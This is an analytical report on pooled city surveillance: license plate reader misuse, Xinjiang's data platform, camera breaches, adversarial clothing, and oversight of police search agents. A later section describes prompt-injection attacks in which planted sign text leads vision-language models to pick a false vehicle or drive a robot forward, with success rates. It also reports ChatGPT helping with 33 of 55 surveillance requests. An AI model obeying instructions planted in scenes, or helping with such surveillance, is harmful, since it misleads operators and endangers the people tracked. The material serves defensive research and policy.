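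Many of these searches are legal. ICE has cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). Florida's governor enrolled nearly 800 wildlife officers in a federal program that gives local police some immigration powers. 404 Media's *Florida's wildlife cops are searching thousands of Flock cameras for ICE* found that the state's wildlife agency then ran immigration searches that included cameras at Ball State University in Indiana. The 74's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026) found similar searches in school districts' logs.

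Flock says each community should decide whether to help federal agents. That is reasonable for a department searching its own cameras, but in a shared network one community's decision also applies to cameras that another community paid for. Illinois forbids agencies in other states from using its plate data for immigration enforcement, and Flock made those agencies promise to comply. Flock Safety (2025) then audited their searches and cut off 47 agencies that had run multiple searches for forbidden reasons despite their promise.

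### Searches around protests

EFF also obtained logs of more than 12 million Flock searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of protest-related searches in total, according to The Record's *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds*. Some concerned the "No Kings" demonstrations in June and October 2025.

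Many officers entered only a word such as "protest" and named no crime. Officers ran a few of the searches to protect demonstrators. EFF found that an Arizona officer had logged three searches for "no kings rock threat", and that police in Wichita, Kansas, had run 22 while following up a tip about someone planning harm at protests.

These are a tiny share of 12 million searches, and the logs do not show what police did with the results. They do show that police looked up vehicles in connection with political events without recording a suspected crime. A one-word reason is not enough to tell whether police were monitoring people for their views.

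### New Orleans: live alerts from a private network

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance, stricter than the rules in most US cities, allowed police to use face recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not to scan crowds. The police received live alerts anyway, as The Washington Post revealed in May 2025. The Marshall Project, a news organization that covers criminal justice, described the practice the following month.

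The alerts came from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit founded by a former police officer. It had about 200 cameras with face recognition, many of them on private property. Its software compared passing faces with a list of wanted people and notified officers through a phone app when it found a match. The Post linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests from early 2023 onward. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they complied with the ordinance.

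The network could also be useful in an emergency. When ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, the network's cameras spotted two of them in the French Quarter, and police soon caught one. But the ordinance covered police use of face recognition, while a private group owned the cameras and ran the software. By connecting to the network, officers gained a capability the city had decided not to give them. It is not possible to tell from the known arrests how many people the software wrongly matched.

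### Xinjiang: pooling to control a population

The authorities in Xinjiang have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, and government records. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use to enter information into the platform and receive instructions from it.

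The app's code shows what officials were meant to collect and investigate. The platform could prompt an inquiry when someone used an unusual amount of electricity, when a phone went silent, or when the person buying fuel was not the car's registered owner. None of these is a crime. Each prompt depends on comparing a record with other information, such as normal electricity use or a vehicle register. The electricity rule also shows that at least one government has used the kind of indoor inference described earlier for policing.

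According to a leaked Chinese government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

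The app and the bulletin show that officials used pooled data to select people, and that detention often followed. It is less certain how the central software weighed the data, because Human Rights Watch examined the app but not the system behind it. It is also unclear how many of these people officials would have detained without the platform. The software alone cannot explain the campaign, which also relied on huge numbers of police and informants.

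Newer evidence on large language models is thinner. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights protests and was meant to pass its findings to Chinese authorities. In October 2025, OpenAI described another banned account, whose user wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. These cases are evidence of what some people wanted to build, but they do not establish that either system was used or that language models now search China's camera networks.

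In a separate test, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. Hussain did not design the set to estimate how often ChatGPT would help in general.

### Does being watched change lawful behavior?

People who know someone is tracking them change their behavior. A Wisconsin deputy whose plate a colleague had searched 16 times in one day told the Post she didn't leave her house for a week. Other women began driving relatives' cars. It is harder to tell whether people change their behavior when they know only that a system might be recording them, which researchers call a chilling effect.

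*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared the trend in monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the June 2013 revelations about US internet surveillance. Views fell by about 20%, although reading the articles was legal throughout. The timing supports a chilling effect, but interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and this comparison can't completely rule out that explanation.

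*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more face recognition technology after unrest in their areas. To estimate the technology's effect on unrest, the economists used the fact that protests are more common in some kinds of weather. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest where local governments had bought more of the technology.

The Chinese result matches critics' fears about pooled cameras, but protests could have fallen because people stayed home out of caution or because police stopped them first. The result also comes from a state that punishes protest severely. The Wikipedia study is closer to conditions in a democracy, but it measured reading at home. Neither study shows how many people would skip a demonstration or a clinic visit because of plate readers in a US city.

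### How much misuse can the logs reveal?

Flock's defenders argue that the stalking cases show misuse is rare and gets punished. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of its investors, told the Post that about 40 officers were "an infinitesimally small number" among hundreds of thousands, and that they had faced consequences because of Flock. Savannah's mayor said that "the safeguards worked" after the city fired six police employees (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*).

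The logs are an advantage over older methods, since an officer who follows an ex-girlfriend in a patrol car may leave no record. A Flock search appears in the audit log of every agency whose cameras it covered, so a request to one department can expose searches from all over the country. The Danville log revealed immigration searches by other departments this way. Without such logs, the Texas search might never have become public.

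The known cases are also few compared with Flock's 140,000 active users. Fifty officers would be about one in 2,800. However, that rate counts only people who were caught, so it is weak evidence of how many others there are.

Georgia gives a rough idea of how many cases might be missing. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that 57 of the 170 incidents in the Institute for Justice's database in late August 2026 were in Georgia, which has only about 3% of the US population. Georgia's officers probably don't misuse plate readers ten times as often as officers elsewhere. More cases may have been recorded there because many departments had begun to audit their searches, and because Georgia is one of at least eight states where such misuse is a crime. If the whole country had recorded incidents at Georgia's rate, the database would have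 held about 1,700 instead of 170.

That estimate could be too high, because Flock is based in Atlanta and its cameras may be unusually common in Georgia. The database also includes camera errors and wrongful stops. But Georgia's audits won't have caught everything. The total has kept growing as more departments look, reaching 197 by September and 279 by December.

Many cases of police misusing license plate readers came to light only because someone outside the department noticed. Techdirt's *To The Surprise Of No One, Cops Are Using ALPR Cameras* reports that the Institute for Justice found most stalking incidents surfaced through victims' complaints instead of internal reviews. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters spotted a pattern in the 300 searches a deputy allegedly ran for a woman he wanted to date. A Louisiana deputy searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several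 years before a reporter's inquiry led to his firing. The logs had recorded these searches, but nobody had acted on them.

In April 2026, Flock introduced an optional tool that scans the logs for suspicious patterns. By August, only about one in four agencies had turned it on. According to CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*, a Georgia sheriff whose own audit led to firings blamed both the police and Flock, saying the company had "failed from the beginning". Capelouto (2026) reported in *Flock tightens guardrails* that Flock announced further safeguards after the Post's investigation.

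Even a diligent reviewer can find only misuse that looks different from normal work. These cases, from the Post and the Institute for Justice, include allegations that no court has yet tested:

| What the user does | What a reviewer would see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Searches one plate over and over | An obvious pattern | A Texas officer's 10,000 searches |
| Gives a false but plausible reason | An ordinary search | A Wisconsin officer's "welfare" checks |
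| Uses a colleague's login | The wrong person's name | An Indianapolis officer's 1,000 searches for his ex-wife |
| Asks a colleague to search | A search by someone with valid access | Ten searches for a co-worker in Hall County, Georgia |
| Puts a plate on a watch list | Perhaps one entry, followed by automatic alerts | A Florida deputy's alerts for an actress |

Vague search reasons make misuse harder to detect. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common reasons entered, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that fewer than 3% of searches were linked to a criminal case. In New York, officers appear to have hidden some immigration searches behind vague or missing reasons, according to S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against police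 surveillance.

Close review can also clear officers. Hall County's sheriff's office examined 758 searches and flagged 85, or 11%, then linked some of those to homicides, stolen vehicles and arrest warrants. The share of improper searches among the 758 was therefore below 11%, but the published figures do not show how far below. A city could get a sound estimate by checking a random sample of all searches, including those that look normal, against case files.

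Audits most easily catch people who typed the same plate hundreds of times. An agent could watch a car for months after a single request. If the log recorded only that request, it would not show the repetition that exposed many of these officers.

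## What can an outside attacker do with a pooled system?

An outsider who gets into a pooled system can search it much as the officers in the stalking cases did, but without leaving their own name in the log. One stolen account or faulty server can give an attacker access to every connected camera, the stored video, the maps and the search tools. An attacker can also deceive the system by sending it false data or changing what its cameras see.

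### One break-in instead of many

An intruder who guesses a shop's camera password can watch the shop, but would have to break into many other systems to follow a customer across town. In a pooled system, the operator has already joined the feeds and made them searchable, so an intruder who gains access to the search can use it to follow the customer.

The main argument for pooling is that specialists can protect one central system better than thousands of owners can protect their own devices. A supplier can update every camera at once and watch all the logins for unusual activity, while many separate cameras get no such care. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) cites a 2026 scan that found nearly three million unprotected feeds worldwide. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that attackers targeting cameras in the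 Middle East used flaws that owners could have fixed, in some cases since 2017. Israel's cybersecurity chief said that Iranian forces took over a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute of Science just before a strike there in June 2025. Check Point Research, part of a security company, considers its findings consistent with Iran using hacked cameras to support missile attacks and assess the damage.

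Central protection can make the average camera safer while making the worst break-in much larger. Suppose 1,000 organizations each run 100 cameras, and attackers break into 2% of the organizations each year, reaching about 2,000 cameras. If a single supplier connects all 100,000 cameras and has a 0.5% chance of a break-in each year, the expected number of cameras reached per year falls to 500, but a successful attacker reaches all 100,000 at once instead of 100.

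The difference is even greater for someone who wants to follow a person past ten cameras with ten different owners. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that attackers hold all ten in the same year is 0.02¹⁰, which is practically zero. With the single supplier, it is 0.5%. But owners who buy the same make of camera share its flaws, so they are less protected than this calculation implies.

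### Verkada: a support account that opened 150,000 cameras

Verkada sells cloud-connected security cameras to businesses, schools and hospitals. The fullest public account of its 2021 breach is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). On March 8, 2021, an intruder exploited a flaw in a customer support server and took over a "Super Admin" account with access to more than 150,000 live cameras. The intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals, children at play and prisoners in their cells.

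The intruder also used Verkada's "People Analytics" tool, which could filter images of people by gender or clothing color and search them by face. The stolen data included audio recordings, floor plans, Wi-Fi credentials, and customers' lists of people and vehicles of interest. The intruder could also run commands on the cameras. The supplier's support accounts already gave access to all of the hospitals and prisons, so this could happen without those customers sharing video with one another.

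The figure of 150,000 is the number of cameras the intruder could have opened. According to the complaint, Verkada's investigation found that the intruder accessed thousands, some for more than 90 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* reports the company's position that there is no evidence of access beyond some of 97 customers' cameras. Both accounts can be true, since a large customer may own hundreds of cameras.

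The case also weakens the argument for central protection, which depends on the supplier monitoring its own systems. Two outside firms had warned Verkada about gaps in its logging and monitoring after an earlier intrusion in December 2020. The government alleges that the company failed to fix known problems, and that it learned of the March breach only when a news outlet asked for comment. In July 2021, after Verkada tried to improve its security, another assessor found a flaw that let attackers retrieve video belonging to other organizations.

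### Flock: cameras open to anyone

In late 2025, researchers Benn Jordan and Jon Gaines found Flock cameras that anyone could watch online without a password. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* counts at least 60, all Condor models, which can turn and zoom to follow people. Visitors could also download 30 days of video, read logs and change settings. A reporter confirmed the exposure by standing in front of a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watching the live feed on a phone.

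On a bike path in Brookhaven, Georgia, one exposed camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him. Minutes later he appeared on another exposed camera farther along the path, so the observers could follow him without Flock's search software. Jordan said he also used the footage and public investigation tools to identify specific people.

A Flock spokesperson told the Florida broadcaster WPTV that the exposure was "an isolated configuration issue". The OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) classes it as an incident rather than a hazard because the exposure actually happened. The OECD entry draws on press coverage, so it is not independent confirmation.

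The Flock exposure was much smaller than Verkada's. The researchers reached the control panels of sixty cameras, a tiny share of Flock's network, but not the database that police search. The reporter's test proves that outsiders could watch, but not that a stalker or burglar did.

### Tehran: watching the bodyguards

On February 28, 2026, an Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report, published after the strike, that Israel had gained access to the cameras years earlier. According to the report, one camera happened to show where Khamenei's bodyguards parked. Israeli intelligence used the cameras to build files on the guards' addresses, their work schedules and the officials they protected, and used algorithms to sort through the wider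 mass of data. Israel could therefore learn about Khamenei, who was closely guarded, by studying the routines of the people around him.

Other news organizations have since supported the central claim with their own sources. A senior Israeli defense official told NPR (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026) that Israel located Khamenei thanks to the hacked cameras. An intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation both told Kang and Mednick of the Associated Press that the cameras had played a part. The person briefed on the operation also said that hackers had controlled almost all of the city's traffic cameras for years and sent the data to servers in Israel.

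All these sources are anonymous, and the Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press. NPR has not confirmed the claim that Israel combined the footage with billions of other data points to create a bank of targets. The cameras' contribution is also hard to judge because the CIA had a human source too. It is unclear from the accounts whether the hackers entered a central system or took over cameras separately, so they are weaker evidence of the danger of a single login than the Verkada case is.

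Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to protests, which let the government watch its opponents. A foreign military was then able to use the cameras to spy on the government. Iran had plenty of warning that they were vulnerable. In 2022 a group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and in September 2025 a senior member of parliament said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at Tehran's intersections.

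An intruder who gets only raw video can still search it with their own tools. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Kang and Mednick that AI systems can now do much more of the work of finding a person in hacked footage.

### Clothing that hides people from two kinds of camera

Some attackers want to mislead the system rather than spy through it, and they may not need to break in. Researchers have designed clothing patterns that make a detector miss the wearer. Cities might hope that a thermal camera would still find someone an ordinary camera misses, because it records heat instead of color.

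Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, tested clothing designed to defeat both visible and thermal cameras. It hid people 99.6% of the time in simulation and 71.0% in real scenes. The real test used five volunteers, indoors and outdoors, at 2 to 15 meters and from all angles. The same detectors missed people in ordinary clothes about 14% of the time. An attacker can therefore make two kinds of sensor fail together, even if they seldom do so by accident.

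A person whom the clothing hides in most images may still be detected while crossing a city. If the clothing works in 71% of images and each result is independent, the chance of staying hidden in ten images in a row is only about 3%. The real chance should be higher, since a viewing angle that helps the wearer can last for several seconds. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) likewise says that tracking over time may recover someone whom a detector missed in one frame.

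Pooled systems have a particular weakness here, because people usually search the records that detectors create. If the detector misses someone throughout a clip, the software creates no record of that person, so a later search will not return the clip. A guard watching the same video would see the person and might notice the unusual clothes.

### Signs that a model reads as instructions

Vision-language models can read text in a scene, such as a street sign or the name on a van, and may treat it as an instruction. An attacker could exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in material that a model processes. An older detector that only finds people and cars does not have this weakness because it does not follow written instructions.

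Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on several AI systems, including one that helps a drone find a described vehicle. In one example, the system was looking for a police car and chose a civilian car with false lettering. On images not used to design the signs, the attack succeeded 91% of the time against a system using GPT-4o and 66.5% of the time against one using InternVL, an open model. Without a sign, the GPT-4o system made the intended mistake 0% of the time and the InternVL system 15% of the time.

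The signs also worked on a small robotic vehicle that should have stopped for an obstacle. The GPT-4o version moved forward in 88% to 93% of tests, and the InternVL version in 42% to 54%. In one case the model identified moving forward as a possible cause of a collision but still followed the sign. These rates apply to an attacker who knows the task and the developers' instructions to the model, which a stranger on the street often would not know.

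An attack's success depends heavily on the model and the distance from the camera. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on photographs from smart glasses in controlled indoor scenes. The attacks worked up to 96% of the time on digitally altered images and up to 60% in real settings. Against the most vulnerable model, success fell from about 67% at one meter to 29% at 2.5 meters. Four models never exceeded 12% at any tested distance. Street cameras are usually much farther away than smart glasses, though many can zoom in. Stronger models have also come out since the study.

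Li and colleagues also tried a filter that finds suspicious text and blurs it before the model sees the image. It often cut the attacks' success rate by more than 80%. But a filter that blurred too much would hide useful evidence, such as the lettering on a van the system is looking for.

Neither study tested an agent that searches many feeds, but misleading such an agent could do more harm than causing a model to give one wrong answer about one image. An agent that follows an instruction on a sign might skip a camera, discard the correct candidate or set an alert on someone else's car. Checks outside the model, like those in CamAgent, could limit this damage if they refused tool calls that the original request does not justify.

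### How false data spreads, and what can expose it

An intruder who controls a sensor can also send false data directly, or replay old video so that an occupied corridor looks empty. Encryption does not stop this if the data come from a genuine device with valid credentials.

One false record can spread errors to many others. Suppose an intruder adds a license plate reading that places a nurse's car beside a robbery at 14:10. A detective searches for vehicles near the robbery, finds the plate, looks up the nurse's name in the vehicle register, and copies both into a case file. An agent may later count the case file and the plate reading as separate evidence, as it might with an accidental error. Deleting the false reading would not correct the case file or cancel an alert already set.

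Other sensors can expose the false record if they cover the same place or show that the claimed event was impossible. A camera at the scene might show no such car, or a plate reader across town might have recorded it at 14:09. With only two conflicting records, however, the software can detect the conflict but cannot determine which record is false.

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a way to use such conflicts to detect compromised sensors in a smart city. The software estimates what each sensor should see, allowing for buildings and vehicles that block its view, and compares this with what the sensor reports. It lowers the trust rating of sensors that report nonexistent objects or omit objects they should see, which reduces their influence on the shared picture. In simulations, the method removed 94% of the error that attacks caused and identified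 compromised sensors with nearly 90% accuracy.

A careful attacker can get around an overall trust score by lying about only one thing. Suppose the score is

*α* / (*α* + *β*),

where *α* counts the reports that other sensors support, *β* counts those they contradict, and both start at 1. A camera makes 990 correct reports and hides one van ten times. Its overall score is 991/1,002, or 99%. If the software scores its reports about the van separately, the result is 1/12, or 8%. Watching for longer need not help, because the true reports accumulate along with the false ones.

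*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps a separate score for a sensor's reports about an object once those reports repeatedly look suspicious. The lowest of these scores limits how far the software trusts the sensor. The software checks a suspect sensor only against other sensors, so that a false report cannot support itself. On simulated data from connected vehicles, this improved detection by up to 0.427 over Hallyburton and Pajic's method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test assumed a single attacker and other vehicles with relevant views. Many city cameras are the only ones covering their street, so nothing would contradict their false reports.

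A camera and a door log rarely fail for the same accidental reason, but an intruder may be able to alter the records from both through one administrator account. A city could reduce this risk by giving the pooled system read-only access to each owner's data and keeping the original records under the owner's separate login. Investigators could then compare a suspicious record with an original that the intruder had not reached.

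## Can people supervise an agent that runs its own searches?

Cities and police forces already have ways to supervise pooled systems. Each user logs in under their own name and gives a reason for each search, and the system deletes records after a set time. Auditors review a sample of searches, and in some cities the council must approve each new technology before the police can use it. These controls work best when an officer types one search at a time into one system, but an agent takes many steps for each instruction, moves between databases, and can keep working after the officer's shift ends.

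### What the usual controls assume

A login normally identifies the person who chose a search, but when an agent runs the search, its operators have to decide whose name goes in the log. If the agent uses the requesting officer's account, the log fills with searches the officer didn't choose and may never have seen. If the agent has its own account, hundreds of officers' requests appear under one name, and a reviewer can't see that one officer keeps asking about the same woman. Each log entry should record the officer, the agent and the request that led to the search.

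A stated reason can cover a search for one plate, but an agent may run many other searches under the same reason. Suppose an officer enters a case number and asks where the red van went. The agent finds eleven red and orange vans, looks up their owners, and checks which of them have been arrested before. Every lookup carries the same real case number, so nothing in the log looks wrong. But at least ten of the owners have nothing to do with the case, and the officer never gave a reason for checking their arrest records.

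Retention limits apply to the original records, but an agent can make new records from them. If it writes a weekly note on the usual routes of the cars in a district, those notes remain after the plate reads are deleted. An officer could do the same by hand, but only for a few cars.

Councils usually approve one technology at a time. But eight separately approved systems can be joined in 28 pairs, or in 247 combinations of two or more. Few councils would want to vote on each one. They could instead vote on which kinds of data the police may combine, and require a new vote when a software update adds another kind.

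### One request, fifty searches

Han and colleagues describe planning as breaking a goal into smaller ones and putting them in order. Some of the city agents they survey also hand parts of a task to other models. A one-sentence request from an officer can therefore produce a long list of searches, possibly recorded across several programs' logs.

Suppose a police department handles 200 requests a day and audits 5% of the entries in its log. If an agent runs 50 searches for each request, the audit grows as follows:

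| | Officers run the searches | An agent runs the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 | 200 |
| Searches in the log | 200 | 10,000 |
| Entries in a 5% audit | 10 | 500 |
| Work, at three minutes an entry | 30 minutes | 25 hours |

Few departments would hire three more auditors. If the auditor still checked only ten entries, the chance of catching any particular improper search, such as an unnecessary lookup of someone's relatives, would fall from 5% to 0.1%.

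Auditing requests instead of searches would work better. The auditor could pick ten requests and read everything the agent did for each. Steps are easier to understand alongside others in the same plan, so each might take 30 seconds to review instead of three minutes, or about four hours a day in total. That is still eight times the original work, but the auditor could see whether the agent had drifted from what the officer asked for.

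Some leads come from an old request or from no request. Flock's OS Investigate can look for a pattern overnight and deliver the results before the next shift. If an agent checked 20,000 cars against a pattern every night, one instruction would lead to 7.3 million checks in a year. An auditor might have no case file to compare these checks with, because there might be no case yet. The auditor would do better to ask whether the pattern was reasonable and how many of the people it flagged turned out to have done nothing wrong.

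Officers can also edit the tool's prewritten prompts, so approving the original wording gives limited control over what they search for. One prompt looks for vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. If drivers visited shops at random, once every five days on average, about 2.3% of them would make at least three visits in three days, or 460 drivers in a district with 20,000. If an officer changed the prompt to two or more visits in seven days, the search would match about 41%, or 8,200 drivers. Both versions look like a search for shoplifters. A department could limit the damage by making the software show how many people a prompt matches before it shows who they are.

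### Who answers for a wrong lead?

Suppose the agent wrongly picks out a nurse's car, and police stop her. A shop may own the camera, one company may run the search platform, and another may supply the language model. Each of them has only part of the record, as do the police who decided to stop her. The shop doesn't know that anyone searched its video. The model's supplier may have received only short requests that looked like routine text processing, which is why the agent in Chen and colleagues' profiling study was refused so rarely. The platform company has the tool calls, and the officer has the finished report.

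Each of them can also blame someone else. The platform company can say its results are only leads, and the officer can say the software produced the lead. A contract can prevent some of this by requiring one party to keep the complete record and answer complaints. The police department is the most natural choice because it chose to use the agent and is the only one of the four with the power to stop the nurse.

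### Flock's August 2026 safeguards

Flock announced new controls on August 13, 2026, after the Washington Post's report on officers who had misused plate readers. Constantin (2026), in *Flock Safety privacy changes*, reports that Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven and made search audits compulsory. The system will automatically lock out users whose activity looks unusual, and officers will have to attach case codes to their searches by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web. In its announcement, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, the company also invited competitors to meet the same standard.

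The mandatory audits are probably the largest improvement. Only about one agency in four had turned on Flock's optional tool for detecting misuse, and many of the known stalkers had searched for the same plate hundreds of times. If software always checks for such patterns, it should find them much sooner than a victim or a reporter would.

Requiring case codes should stop officers from entering reasons such as "la la la la". A computer can check whether a code belongs to a real case, but it can't verify a reason like "inv". An officer can still attach a real code to an unrelated search, so someone has to compare at least a sample of searches with the details of the cases cited.

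The seven-day limit would also restrict how far back searches can go where agencies accept it. The witness search in OS Investigate covers 14 days, so it would lose half its data. In Johnson County, Texas, the wider search for the woman who had an abortion went back a month. Shorter records should also make people harder to identify, as the Singapore study of phones and transit cards suggests. But seven days is only the default. Tsui (2026) notes in *Flock Cameras Will Now Keep Your Car's Photos For 7 Days* that jurisdictions can still choose 30 days or longer. Shorter retention can also hinder investigators, because victims report some crimes weeks later.

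Critics of OS Investigate say Flock designed these controls for searches that a person starts, and that the controls may not capture the tool's automated leads and editable prompts. Flock responds that the tool is a separate product and still in development.

That answer leaves Flock time to add controls, but it does not settle whether the August rules will apply to the new tool. The lockouts, for example, would be hard to apply to an agent. If the software locked out anyone who ran more than 100 searches in an hour, an agent running 50 per request would exceed the limit on its third request. Flock would have to exempt the agent or set the limit much higher, and an officer who used it to check on an ex-partner ten times a day would then go unnoticed. A better control would count how often a user, or an agent working for that user, searches for the same plate or person. This would catch an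 officer who typed in the same plate every morning or asked an agent to watch for it.

Case codes have a similar gap, because an officer looking for unknown patterns has no case to cite until the search finds something. The department could issue a general code for such work, but it would be no more informative than "inv" was. Without one, the department would have to give up the overnight searches that Flock promotes as a main benefit of the tool.

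Outsiders would also learn less from the logs. The website Have I Been Flocked lets drivers check whether an agency has searched for their plate, using logs that its organizers requested from more than 6,500 agencies. The organizers warn that their data are incomplete and often redacted. A search by behavior doesn't include a plate number, so a driver whom an agent had flagged would find nothing on the site unless the log also recorded which vehicles the search returned.

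### Recording the plan and stopping it in time

Keeping a full record of an agent's work is technically easy. An agent like the one Hindsbo and colleagues built already keeps a history of its tool calls, because the model uses it to choose the next one. At two kilobytes a step, a record of 10,000 searches a day would take up about 20 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video. Flock's chief executive has said that a person can retrace every step of Night Shift, the earlier name for OS Investigate, so the company presumably keeps a similar record.

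The record of each search should include the exact prompt, any edits to it, the databases the agent opened, the candidates it rejected, and the model version. Without the rejected candidates, a reviewer could not find, for example, a van that the agent dropped because its driver had stopped for fuel. A full record is also sensitive because it holds the names and movements of everyone the agent considered, which would be very useful to a thief.

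Reading the log takes the most work, and software can help choose which entries people read. Suppose ten of the day's 10,000 searches are improper, and a screening program catches eight of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. A reviewer would have about 108 entries to read and would find eight improper searches. A random 5% sample would have 500 entries and contain an average of 0.5 improper searches. These rates are only an illustration, and a city would have to test the program on searches the city had already judged. If the screening program uses the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes.

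A log helps only after the fact, but an approval step can prevent harm. In CamAgent, the wildlife camera system described earlier, ordinary software checks the model's plan before any tool runs. A police system could use the same design to hold certain steps until a supervisor approves them. Good candidates are attaching a name to a record, searching another agency's cameras, setting an alert, launching a drone, and widening the search beyond the place and time in the request.

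The staff time needed depends on how many steps require approval. If a supervisor spent one minute approving each of two steps per request, 200 requests a day would take almost seven hours, which is one person's job. If all 50 steps needed approval, the department would need about 21 people, and the agent would save no time. Research on automation bias suggests that supervisors who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them. In an emergency, the software could let the agent continue without approval and require a review by the next day.

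Rules enforced outside the model are more dependable than instructions given to it. Privacy instructions gave mixed results in tests by Ko and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, whereas a check on tool calls can block a lookup in an identity database even if the model describes the lookup as harmless. Nobody has published a test of such checks on a police agent, so their effect on investigations is unknown.

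### Keeping some data apart

The most direct protection against unwanted identification is to deny the agent access to records that hold names. Agents sometimes put names to anonymous records without being asked, as they did in Ko and colleagues' tests. An agent that can search plate reads but not the vehicle register or commercial identity databases cannot put names to those plates by itself.

An officer could still copy a plate into another system by hand. If that took five minutes for one plate from a robbery, it would take five hours to name the owners of the 60 cars seen most often in a neighborhood. The rule would slow broad searches far more than narrow ones. It would also delay some urgent searches, such as finding the family of a lost person with dementia, so most departments would want an exception. Keeping systems separate can also be dangerous. In Minab, the analyst's correction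 never reached the target database.

Withholding the map of camera positions would make it harder for an agent to choose cameras, since IoT-Brain planned badly without map checks. But it would do little to stop the agent from matching people once it has the images. Fu and colleagues report that their matching system, CityGuard, ranked the right person first in 97.5% of searches with exact camera positions, 97.1% with positions blurred by about five meters, and 95.2% with no positions.

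Another option is to process data on the device. A plate reader could hold the list of stolen cars, compare each plate with it, and send only the matches to the police. The other reads would never leave the camera, so neither an agent nor an intruder in the central system could search them later. Police would keep most of the benefit of stolen-car alerts, but detectives could no longer look up which cars had passed the scene of a murder discovered two days later. The protection also depends on who controls the software. Flock has promised an update that would let its existing plate readers record video, and a later update could as easily make them send every read.

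Deleting a record works only if its copies are deleted too. Before a license plate record expires, an agent may have copied it into a report, a case file and its own memory. Each copy would need a label giving its source and deletion date. The same kind of label would help prevent double counting. Copies that become evidence would have to be kept, since the defense may need them too.

### Adding noise: differential privacy

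Some engineers want a mathematical guarantee instead of a rule that someone has to enforce. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the output of a program, by adding random noise. The program must behave almost the same way whether or not that person's data are included. For any possible output, it has to satisfy

P(output with the person's data) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(output without them) + *δ*,

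and the same with the two sides exchanged. The number *ε* is the privacy budget, and a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. At *ε* = 0.1, including a person's data can raise the probability of an output by about 11%. At *ε* = 5, it can make an output 148 times as likely. The number *δ* is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000.

This works very well for counts. Suppose 1,204 cars cross a bridge in an hour, and each car counts once. With *ε* = 0.5, a standard method randomly adds or subtracts about two cars on average, so the city might publish 1,202. The error is too small to matter to a traffic engineer, and nobody can tell from the number whether a particular driver crossed. Many of the uses cities cite for smart sensors, such as timing traffic lights, need only totals like this.

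Finding a particular person is harder to reconcile with such a guarantee. CityGuard adds noise to each stored embedding, the list of numbers that describes how someone looks. The standard formula for the amount of noise is

*σ* = *S* × √(2 ln(1.25/*δ*)) / *ε*,

where *σ* is the typical size of the noise in each number and *S*, the sensitivity, is the largest change that the protected data can make to the embedding. Halving *ε* doubles the noise.

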